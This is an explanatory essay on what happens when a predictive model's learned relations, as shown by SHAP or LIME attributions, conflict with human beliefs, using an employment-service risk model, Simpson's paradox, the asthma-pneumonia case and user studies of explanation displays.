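# Explanations when a model's learned relations conflict with human beliefs

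## What is a conflict between a model's learned relations and a person's beliefs?

Banks use predictive models to estimate which borrowers will default, and employment offices use them to estimate which job seekers will struggle to find work. Such a model computes an estimate from facts about a case, called features, and a person often makes the final decision. That person usually has views about what the features mean. Sometimes those views conflict with the model, as when a feature raises the model's estimate but the person's experience suggests it should lower it. Many systems display an explanation next to each prediction, which lets the person see the disagreement.

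*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes one such disagreement at a public employment service in the European Union, where counselors must judge how likely newly registered unemployed people are to stay involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers gave counselors a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high, and compared what drove the model's ratings with what drove the counselors' changes to them. The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. Counselors tended to lower graduates' ratings, which is consistent with believing that a degree protects against long-term unemployment.

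### What the model learns and what an explanation displays

The developers of the employment model used supervised learning. They gave an algorithm, XGBoost, the records and outcomes of past job seekers, and it adjusted a function until the function's outputs fit those outcomes. XGBoost builds the function by adding up many small decision trees. According to *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same project, the model used 95 features, 89 about the candidate and six about the job center. A learned relation is a statistical link between one of these features and the outcome, which the algorithm finds in the records and the function uses. Its direction can vary, since a tree can split on age first and then treat a degree one way for older candidates and another way for younger ones.

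A counselor cannot read a function like that. A feature attribution is a substitute that explains one prediction at a time by giving each feature a positive or negative share of the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive method of this kind needs a reference point. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and a reference prediction, which is often the average.

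Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the model's average predicted risk is 0.30, and for one candidate, a 58-year-old graduate, it predicts 0.50. The attribution splits the gap of 0.20 into +0.15 for age and +0.05 for the degree:

0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50

Compared with the average candidate, this candidate's age raised the prediction by fifteen percentage points and the degree raised it by five. These numbers describe how the model calculated its prediction. In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues warn that readers easily mistake such a statement for a claim about the labor market, as if the degree itself kept people out of work.

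Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the attribution method that the employment service used. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts at the average prediction, the base value, and reveals the features one after another, recording how the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose that graduates of all ages have an average predicted risk of 0.28, and 58-year-olds with and without degrees an average of 0.38. The shares then come out like this:

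| Order of revealing | Share of age | Share of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then degree | 0.30 to 0.38: +0.08 | 0.38 to 0.50: +0.12 |
| Degree, then age | 0.28 to 0.50: +0.22 | 0.30 to 0.28: −0.02 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.05 |

In this example, graduates as a group have a slightly lower predicted risk than the average candidate, as the counselor would expect. The display still puts a plus sign next to the degree because, among 58-year-olds, the model links a degree with a much higher risk. A counselor would be wrong to read "+0.05" as applying to graduates in general.

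With 95 features, nobody can work through every order by hand, and software takes shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts assume that features vary independently, but age and education are related. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways of treating the features not yet revealed. One fills them in with values from other cases, and the other averages over cases that share the features already revealed. The two methods give the same result only when the features are independent.

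SHAP's own guide, *waterfall plot*, explains how to read one common display. The plot starts at the bottom with the expected output. Red bars push the value up and blue bars push it down until it reaches the prediction. If there are more than ten rows, the plot groups the least influential features together. Newcomers may misread the units, because the bars for XGBoost classifiers show log-odds by default. On that scale, a probability of 0.30 is about −0.85, and a total of zero means a probability of 0.50, not an absence of risk.

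That guide's own example model, which predicts whether people earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s, has a disputed feature. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability. The guide notes that small capital gains in this model predict a lower income than no gains at all, though most readers would expect investment profits to go with a high income. The guide leaves the reason open.

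LIME, the other widely known method, produces a similar-looking display in a different way. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, LIME makes many altered copies of the case by deleting some of its parts, such as words from a text. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the results. That linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In one example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it.

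A doctor can read the plus and minus signs in such a list much as in a SHAP plot. The sizes need more care, because Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual settings the shares may not add up to the prediction. The result also depends on which altered copies the program happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty in detail.

Whether a disagreement appears can depend on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A display of six features might include the degree under one method and omit it under another.

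### Prior beliefs and conflict

A prior belief is what a person believes about how a feature relates to the outcome before seeing the model's output. People often share such beliefs about specific pairs of things. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), participants rated the causal link in 56 pairs of concepts. Ratings varied widely between pairs, but participants largely agreed on each one. The five pairs that the researchers had picked as spurious, including ice cream sales and shark attacks, had the five lowest average ratings.

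Wan and colleagues write R_h for the person's own representation of the task. It may be a worked-out causal model or just a rule of thumb, such as "graduates find work". R_a is the representation that the person attributes to the algorithm. Let U = u₀ stand for "has a college degree", 1 for long-term unemployment and −1 for its absence. The counselor's case then looks like this:

R_h: {U = u₀} ↦ −1

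R_a: {U = u₀} ↦ 1

A conflict is a case in which the model's representation and the person's link the same feature value to opposite outcomes. The person chooses an action based on the case and both representations. Wan and colleagues write this choice as a mapping I × R × R → A, where I is the set of possible cases, R is the set of representations that a human can interpret, and A is the set of available actions. A counselor's available actions are to keep the model's rating, raise it or lower it. Raising or lowering it is an override, a final decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

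They prefer this notation to talk of trust. They argue that feelings of trust or aversion stay fairly constant while someone works with a system, so those feelings cannot explain why the same counselor accepts one rating and changes the next. R_h and R_a can explain this because they apply differently to different candidates.

R_a is part of the counselor's understanding of the software, and it may describe the software poorly. Counselors who see only ratings can still form some idea of what drives them, but an attribution gives them a ready-made one. Wan and colleagues treat this idea as a compression, R_a = ψ(h), in which the explanatory method ψ reduces the full learned function h to something smaller, such as a list of six features. Compression loses detail, so a person's beliefs can conflict with a simplification that doesn't hold in the model, as the example of the 58-year-old graduate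 shows. The definition also counts only differences in direction. If a counselor thinks that a degree lowers the risk a lot and the display shows it lowering the risk a little, the difference is one of size and is not a conflict in this sense.

### Do people expect few, strong causes?

Wan and colleagues assume that counselors hold simple beliefs, in which a few features each have a clear effect. This assumption comes from psychology. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, other things being equal. In *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (2008), Lu, Yuille and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical proposal about what people expect before seeing any data.

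Their setting has one effect, one candidate cause, and a background that stands for every other cause. The strength of the candidate, w₁, is the probability that it produces the effect, and w₀ is the same for the background. The "sparse and strong" prior favors worlds in which one of the two is very strong and the other very weak:

p(w₀, w₁) ∝ e^(−α(w₀ + 1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀ + w₁))

The number α sets how firmly a person expects this. When α is zero, all combinations are equally likely. The model fitted people's judgments of causal strength better with α fixed at 5 than with α at zero.

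If the proposal holds, people should judge a moderately strong cause to be weaker when a strong one is also present. *Causal competition based on generic priors* tests this prediction. A counselor who regards age as the decisive cause of long unemployment would then underrate other factors that add to the risk. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) suggests that this bias may suit a mind with limited computing resources in a world where most things have few relevant causes.

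*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports that sparse and strong priors fit people's judgments better than uniform priors do, but it also cites a more direct measurement that supports "strong" and conflicts with "sparse". That study, *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships* (Yeung and Griffiths, 2015), set out to measure people's expectations without assuming their shape. Its 432 participants judged how proteins affect gene expression, and each person's answers generated the data for their later trials. Over twelve rounds, the influence of the starting data should fade, leaving the participants' prior expectations. Estimates of the candidate cause's strength ended near 80 out of 100 regardless of the starting data. Participants expected a strong candidate cause whether or not the background cause was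 also strong, so there was no sign of the trade-off between the two that a sparse prior predicts.

The experiment is better evidence for "strong" than against "sparse". Estimates for the background cause had not settled by the last round. For causes that produce an effect, they averaged about 40 or 59, depending on where the chain of trials had begun. Other findings on simplicity are also mixed. Among the 544 adults in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, the preference for fewer causes was strong under one causal structure, modest under another and reversed under a third. Ambuehl and colleagues also cite evidence that people tolerate or even prefer compressed causal models when extra detail seems unnecessary for the task.

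"Strong" matters more in a dispute over a single feature. Someone who expects a cause to work almost every time, and always in the same direction, will tend to read "degree: +0.05" as completely contradicting what they know, when it may only be an exception for one kind of candidate. It is uncertain how far this applies to the employment office, because judgments about unnamed genes and proteins are very different from those of a counselor who has spent years working with graduates looking for work.

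### Who might be wrong, and what a correction would be

A conflict shows that R_h and R_a differ, but not which is mistaken. The counselor may be wrong. Perhaps graduates who register at this service really do stay unemployed longer, and the counselor is generalizing from graduates elsewhere. Correcting the error then means changing the counselor's belief, or at least getting the counselor to leave the rating unchanged.

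Ribeiro and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which the reader's prior belief is right. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. One of the words driving its predictions was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The remedy is to repair the data and retrain the model. Until then, the reader should override predictions that depend on that word. Wan and colleagues accept that counselors too may know useful things that the algorithm does not, although in their experiment the conflict was associated with worse decisions. They add that an organization cannot tell in advance whether a conflict will improve or worsen decisions.

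Sometimes the person and the model are each partly right. If the invented figures above were real, the counselor would be right that graduates do slightly better overall, and the model would correctly predict that 58-year-old graduates do worse than others their age. A good correction would add a condition to the counselor's belief ("except among older candidates") and change the display to show which groups it compares. Persuading the counselor that "degrees raise the risk" would replace one overgeneralization with another.

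The model and the counselor can also both be wrong. The model may have learned a chance pattern from old records, the counselor may be repeating an untested belief passed around the office, and the degree may make no difference. Correction then means removing the degree from both the model and the counselor's reasoning, and judging the candidate on everything else. A design that only tries to make the two agree could leave them agreeing on either error.

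A correct belief about a feature doesn't guarantee a correct judgment about a particular case. Suppose the service in the invented example rates any risk above 0.35 as high. Removing the degree's contribution lowers the prediction from 0.50 to 0.45, and reversing its sign lowers the prediction to 0.40. The rating stays high in both cases, so a counselor who is right about degrees could still make a mistake by lowering this candidate's rating because of their degree.

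### Trust and reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They also assume that people who do not trust a model will not use it. This conflates trust, which is a person's attitude toward the system, with reliance, which is what the person does with the system's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance from people's decisions. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

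In the degree example, a counselor's behavior may not match his or her attitude toward the model. The counselor may think less of the model after seeing the degree listed as a risk factor, but keep the high rating because changing it takes effort or invites questions. If the candidate then finds a job within a few months, the counselor has overrelied on the model without trusting it.

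## When the two disagree, who is right?

A counselor may believe that graduates find work sooner while a model links a degree to a higher risk. Both may fit the records, because the direction of a relation can depend on which people one compares.

In another invented example, an employment service looks back at 1,000 graduates and 1,000 people without degrees and counts how many stayed unemployed for a year or more.

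| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 200 of 800 (25%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Non-graduates | 40 of 200 (20%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Overall, graduates did better, by 30% to 40%. Yet younger graduates did worse than younger non-graduates, and older graduates did worse than older non-graduates, by five percentage points each time. Most of the graduates are younger, most of the non-graduates are older, and older people in these records have a much harder time with or without a degree. Each overall rate is an average of the two age-group rates, weighted by the number of people in each:

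Graduates: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%

Non-graduates: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 45% = 40%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A counselor who had met all 2,000 people would rightly remember the graduates as the easier cases. A model that used both age and degree would fit the records exactly by starting at 20% and adding 25 percentage points for being older and five for having a degree. An attribution could show a plus sign next to the degree, which the counselor would see as a conflict with that memory. Both are correct, because the counselor is comparing all graduates with all non-graduates, while the model's five points are the difference between graduates and non-graduates of the same age.

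The comparison within age groups is more useful for predicting one candidate's outcome, because the service knows the candidate's age. An older graduate in these records has a 50% risk. A counselor who lowers that estimate toward 30% is crediting an older person with an advantage that came from other graduates being younger.

### Why neither figure is the effect of a degree

The effect of a degree is the difference between what would happen to the same people with it and without it. The overall gap of ten points in the graduates' favor can't be that, because it mixes the degree with age. One remedy is to give both groups the same ages. Half of the 2,000 people are older, so the adjusted rates are:

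Everyone with a degree: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 50% = 37.5%

Everyone without: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 45% = 32.5%

The degree now seems to add five points. That is the degree's effect only if graduates and non-graduates of the same age don't differ in anything else that matters. If graduates more often live in a region where a large employer has just closed, the five points include the effect of the closure.

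Adjusting can also be a mistake. The same numbers could appear in a table whose columns showed whether people last worked in a growing or shrinking trade, instead of their age. A degree comes before a trade and helps determine it. If degrees got 800 of the graduates into growing trades, that is part of a degree's effect, and the overall ten-point advantage is the better estimate of that effect. Comparing people within the same trade leaves out this benefit. The same counts can therefore support opposite conclusions, and choosing between them requires knowing what influences what.

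Adjusting for a variable can even create a relation where none exists. Suppose that half of graduates and half of non-graduates have a health problem that the records omit. Of the people with the problem, 60% stay unemployed, compared with 20% of the others, and the degree makes no difference, so both groups have a rate of 40%. Suppose also that every non-graduate has been unemployed before, but that among graduates only those with the health problem have. If we compare only people who have been unemployed before, all the graduates have the health problem and 60% of them stay unemployed, while the non-graduates' rate is still 40%, so the degree seems to add 20 percentage points. Earlier unemployment is a "collider" here, a variable that two others (the degree and the health problem) both influence. An employment service may have this problem without adjusting for anything, since its records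 leave out the graduates who never lost a job.

*CAS* (2026), a proposal for a causal attribution score, writes out the difference between explaining a prediction and estimating an effect. SHAP and LIME explain only the gap between a prediction and its reference value, f(x) − f_base. Someone deciding what to do needs

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x],

the expected difference in the outcome Y, for people like this one, between taking action a₁ and taking action a₀. The outcome in the world appears only in the second formula. Getting from records to that quantity takes assumptions. The action must be well defined, people who did and did not receive it must be comparable once the analyst accounts for the recorded features, and both sorts of people must exist in every group. The health example fails this last condition as well, because no non-graduate in it lacks an earlier spell of unemployment.

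### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known medical case shows what can happen when someone acts on a learned relation as if it were causal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks did much better than logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. They scored 0.86 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

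Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

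So the doctors were right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the rule accurately described these asthmatic patients, who had died less often. The hospital needed to follow the doctors' belief when choosing whom to send home, because using the model would have withheld the care that had kept those patients alive. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the care they get, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

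Caruana and colleagues could not adjust for treatment in their pneumonia data because none of the 46 features recorded intensive care. The features covered medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The doctors' knowledge of treatment came from outside the dataset.

The project's staff could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by removing the feature. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and a network would have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same relation but had a weight for asthma that they could change by hand.

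Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features. The asthma relation appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive care explained these two relations as well, but they said that someone would have to investigate, so nobody yet knew whether the model or the human belief was mistaken.

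Correcting the model's asthma term is also difficult. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, which doctors don't believe, and making it positive requires a number that can't be estimated from the data. Deleting the feature and retraining may not remove the pattern either. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves for the remaining features change when a correlated feature is added or removed, so some of asthma's false protective effect might shift to a feature such as chronic lung disease.

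An employment model could have the same flaw. Its developers trained it on what happened to job seekers after counselors had helped them. If counselors had given non-graduates more help, a degree could look harmful for the same reason that asthma looked protective. It is not known whether this happened at the service that Wan and colleagues studied, though their model did use some features about past interventions.

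### How correlated features change Shapley values

Even as a description of the model, an attribution depends on how the software treats features not yet revealed, a choice the display seldom shows. For an older graduate in the first table, with younger and older people, the model predicts 0.50. The average prediction is 0.35, so SHAP has 0.15 to divide between age and the degree, and the split depends on that choice.

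When only the degree is known, the two common treatments give different expected predictions. Conditional Shapley values use the graduates' ages, which gives 0.30, and interventional ones use everybody's, which gives 0.375. Causal Shapley values account for what else would change if the feature changed. If older people had fewer chances to study when they were young, fixing the age changes how many people have degrees, but fixing the degree does not change people's ages.

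| Variant | Prediction from degree alone | Prediction from age alone | Share of degree | Share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.300 | 0.460 | −0.005 | +0.155 |
| Interventional | 0.375 | 0.475 | +0.025 | +0.125 |
| Causal | 0.375 | 0.460 | +0.0325 | +0.1175 |

Each share is again an average over the two orders. For the degree's conditional share, the average is ((0.300 − 0.350) + (0.500 − 0.460)) / 2 = −0.005. The model, the candidate and the prediction are the same in every row, but the degree's share is negative in one row and positive in the others. A counselor might see a conflict or not, depending on a setting in the software.

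Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, showed that adding a redundant feature can also change the result. Suppose the service adds year of birth, coded as the same two age groups, so that it's an exact copy of the age feature. The predictions stay as they were. But the degree now comes after some version of age in two thirds of the possible orders, where before it was half. Their formula for the conditional share of the degree becomes:

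1/3 × (0.300 − 0.350) + 2/3 × (0.500 − 0.460) = +0.010

A column that contains no new information has turned the minus sign into a plus. The two copies of age get 0.07 each, less than half of what age had alone, so age also looks less important. Real features are rarely exact copies, but among 95 features, many will overlap.

Interventional values give no credit to a feature that the model ignores, but computing them breaks the links between features. The software therefore has to run the model on cases that could not exist, such as a 58-year-old who left school three years ago. Because the model never learned from such cases, its output for them can be almost anything. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness to build a discriminatory model whose explanations looked fair.

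The names can mislead too. An "interventional" value describes an intervention on the model's input, like editing a form and resubmitting it, not an intervention in the labor market. The software may also compute something other than the value it is meant to compute. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP, a common program, is meant to compute conditional values but treats features as independent when estimating them, so its results are in effect interventional. Sarpong and Commey ask anyone who publishes Shapley attributions to state which kind they computed.

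Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Conditional values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. This might suit someone looking for hidden reliance on a protected characteristic, but not someone who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions.

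They then tested both kinds of Shapley value on practical tasks. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional values. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional values found more of the 40. We can't learn much about real causes from either result. The loan test measured the model's prediction, not whether anyone repaid. Conditional values did better on the gene test because they spread credit over correlated genes, which is useful when a laboratory will test the candidates afterward.

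### Can an attribution be made causal?

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed the causal variant in the table and illustrates it with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Interventional values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by the temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Causal values also gave credit to the season, which influences the temperature, and so explained the two predictions differently.

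The method needs someone to supply at least a rough order of causes, such as season affecting weather. It still explains the model's prediction. If someone had computed causal values for the pneumonia model, the calculation would have included asthma's false protective effect, because the care that produced it was not among the features.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to do without the human input. It uses the PC algorithm to infer a causal graph from the data, then discounts features whose estimated causal effect on the outcome is weak. The PC algorithm infers the direction of causes from patterns of independence. In the graduate table, each pair of variables remains related when the third is held fixed, so the algorithm has no independence to work with and could not determine whether the columns were ages, which come before the degree, or trades, which come after it. In its standard form,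 the algorithm also assumes that no common cause is missing from the data.

Better definitions do not remove the instability either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, interventional SHAP was no more stable than ordinary SHAP when two correlated features had equal effects. The simulations tested the approximation in the SHAP software, so this result may not apply to every causal variant.

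A feature's absence from a display needs the same caution. *Null importance* (2026) shows that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the variant. The model adds five points for every degree, but the older graduate's conditional share is −0.005. A display of the six largest shares would probably omit a value so close to zero, and a counselor would then see no conflict.

### What readers add to an attribution

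Readers rarely know about any of this, and experiments suggest that they fill the gaps with assumptions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people several kinds of explanation for models that predict disease. One kind ranked features by overall importance without showing whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants judged statements about it as true, false or impossible to infer, and 68% were right about what the ranking did show. The ranking could not support other statements, such as that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Far fewer people recognized these as impossible to infer, and those who got them wrong were more confident than those who got them right. Anyone who answered "true" to the diabetes statement had to get the direction from somewhere else, perhaps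 from their existing beliefs about the disease.

SHAP does show a direction, but people misread that too. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine learning training looked at explanations of a credit decision. All nine correctly read a negative share as lowering the current score. Four also thought the sign and size of a share showed what would happen if the feature changed. One of these four said of three features with negative shares that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

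An example from Kumar and colleagues shows that when a feature has an above-average value and a positive share, raising the value further won't necessarily raise the prediction. Let a model with one feature be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's share is +2. But 2 is the model's maximum, so any change to x would lower the prediction.

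In a follow-up, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi asked 316 participants some questions that could be answered from the explanation and some that could not. People who saw only a SHAP display and a short note on its meaning answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognized only 28.7% of the others as unanswerable. Some of them may have been reluctant to choose "cannot tell" in a quiz. Still, a conversational tool that pointed out the explanation's limits and offered a better-suited one raised the share recognized as unanswerable to 65.7%, even though participants could no longer use the tool when they answered.

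These studies tested people's beliefs about what the model would predict. Neither measured how often people also take the attribution as a fact about the world. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who does. The patient sees that cholesterol contributes most to a predicted heart attack risk and concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to reduce the danger. That conclusion may be wrong about the model, if cholesterol interacts with other features, and about the patient's actual risk.

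Agreement between a model and its users can hide an error they share. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers declared a model useful because some of its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuition. The match would have looked just as good if the managers had mistaken a correlation for a cause and the model had relied on the same correlation.

### Checks that could show who is mistaken

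The easiest check is to ask how the data came about: who is in the records, what was done to them before the outcome was measured, and how staff filled in the form. This check explained the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues also found an odd curve for heart rate in the pneumonia data. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no recorded rate fell between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal pulse as zero. A doctor would have been right to object that a heart rate of 0 doesn't reduce risk, even though the model correctly predicted a lower risk for patients with that entry.

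New data can show whether a relation was a fluke. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumped at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. An employment service could follow its next few thousand registrants and compare graduates with non-graduates of the same age. If the five-point gap disappears, the model had learned noise. If it persists, the counselor should accept it as a prediction, but its cause is still unknown. More records from hospitals that send asthmatic patients to intensive care would only have confirmed the asthma rule. Records from hospitals that treat asthmatic patients differently would be more informative, if their patients were otherwise similar.

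The most direct way to test a causal claim is to change the supposed cause and observe the outcome. Changing the degree field and rerunning the model is easy, but it shows only how the model behaves. Experiments in the world are harder, though biologists can often run them. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which attributes predictions to genes, treats its results as candidates for laboratory experiments. Doctors usually can't withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients at random to measure the effect on deaths, and employment services can't assign degrees at random.

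The service could, however, offer extra job-search help by lottery to graduates and non-graduates of all ages. This would show whom the help benefits, though not what effect a degree has. Knowing who benefits may be what the service most needs when it decides where to send its counselors.

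## How does an explanation draw attention to a disputed feature?

A counselor has to notice that the model treats a degree as raising the risk of long-term unemployment before he or she can check whether it does. Most of a model's learned relations go unnoticed. The software sorts the 95 features by their shares and keeps a few, which the interface shows as rows or bars. The counselor reads some of these and compares them with what he or she expected. A disputed feature can be lost at any of these stages.

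### Which features reach the screen

Take another invented candidate, for whom the model predicts a risk of 0.50 against an average of 0.30. The seven largest shares are:

| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Age | +0.14 |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | +0.09 |
| Recent job training | −0.08 |
| Speaks three languages | −0.06 |
| Region | +0.05 |
| College degree | +0.04 |
| Driver's license | −0.03 |

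The other 88 features together add 0.05. Whether the counselor learns anything about the degree depends on the rule that picks the rows:

| Rule | What the counselor sees |
|---|---|
| Five largest shares | No degree |
| Six largest shares | Degree in the last row, with a plus sign |
| Six shares that raise the prediction most | Degree in the fourth row, with a plus sign |
| Three that raise it most, three that lower it most | No degree |
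| Six largest shares, without signs | Degree in the last row, direction unknown |

The conflict is visible only if the display includes a sixth row. Small changes in the shares can also change which features make the cutoff. If the region's share were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the degree would replace it in the five-row display.

At the employment service, Wan and colleagues' display showed only risk-raising features next to a high rating, only risk-lowering features next to a low rating, and three of each next to a medium rating. A degree could therefore appear next to a high rating only with a plus sign, meaning that it raised the risk, which counselors tended to disbelieve. The rule would also have hidden this candidate's training and languages, the two best reasons to doubt a high rating.

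The size and sign shown for a feature affect how people use it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing a model's output from five features. Everyone who saw signed bars roughly added up the bars on each side. They often looked only at the largest bars, and turned to the small ones when the two sides nearly balanced. One participant justified a choice by mentioning "a very large red bar".

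Unsigned bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students used earlier examples to give each feature a direction, then added up the bars. Others recalled cases with similar values on the most important features, and a few looked for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the values themselves. Some got confused and stopped using the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online study with 335 people and inferred each person's probable strategy from their answers. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 35% of sessions with unsigned bars best fitted a strategy of ignoring the explanation.

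By this account, a degree with a small bar in the last row would get little attention. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects, such as wine quality, on which participants would have few firm beliefs. A small bar might stand out more if its sign looks wrong to the reader.

### What readers compare the explanation with

To think a feature's sign is wrong, a reader must already have some idea of what the explanation should look like. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that without an explanation, people expect the model to decide as they would, and that when they get one, they compare it with the explanation they would have given.

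The theory is about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's classification. It treats reading a map as Bayesian updating. Let x be the picture, e the map, and c a class that the model may have chosen. After seeing the map, the reader's belief that the model chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

where the sum runs over all the classes c′ that the reader is considering. P(c | x) is the reader's belief before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), is how well the map fits class c. It depends on e^P, the map that the reader would have drawn to justify that class:

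p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e^P))]

Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps highlight the same places in the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap. The number λ sets how fast the fit declines as the maps diverge.

In one of their trials, participants who saw only the picture tended to think the model had classified it as a toaster. With the map, they correctly favored "quill". To see how the formula produces such a change, suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at 80% for toaster and 20% for quill, and λ is 4. The map's similarity to the one the reader would draw is 0.2 for a toaster and 0.7 for a quill. The map therefore fits quill e^(4 × (0.7 − 0.2)), or about 7.4, times as well as toaster. This raises the odds of quill against toaster from 1:4 to 7.4:4, and the probability of quill from 20% to about 65%.

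Yang and colleagues tested the theory in a preregistered study with 89 pictures, of which an image classifier had labeled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each picture, participants saw the true label and one other label, and guessed which the classifier had chosen. After exclusions, 41 people had guessed from the picture alone and 46 had also seen a saliency map. Two separate groups supplied the drawings for the formula. One group of 65 people outlined the object the true label referred to, and another of 72 marked the regions they thought had led to the other label.

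Without a map, participants picked the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had labeled only a third of the pictures correctly. Maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate for pictures the classifier got wrong, and about three points less accurate for those it got right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, guesses were worse with the map than without it. The formula predicted a gain of 12 points on the classifier's mistakes without using any information about whether the classifier was right.

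In an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' guesses across all pictures. Part of this fit comes from P(c | x), which they measured by asking the control group about the same pictures. But the predictions became significantly worse when the researchers left out the comparison of maps, or when they replaced cosine similarity with a pixel-by-pixel difference.

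The 73% figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that people expect the model to decide as they would. The pictures were easy for humans, so someone who simply assumed that the classifier was usually right would have made the same guesses. The drawings also came from an unusually uniform group, because Yang and colleagues had excluded anyone whose drawings strayed too far from the average, which removed 95 of the 160 people who outlined the true object.

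The theory doesn't apply directly to counselors. The participants were guessing a hidden classification, but a counselor can already see the rating, so a strange explanation can't change the counselor's mind about what the model predicted. It may instead make the counselor doubt the model or their own belief, and the theory doesn't cover either kind of doubt.

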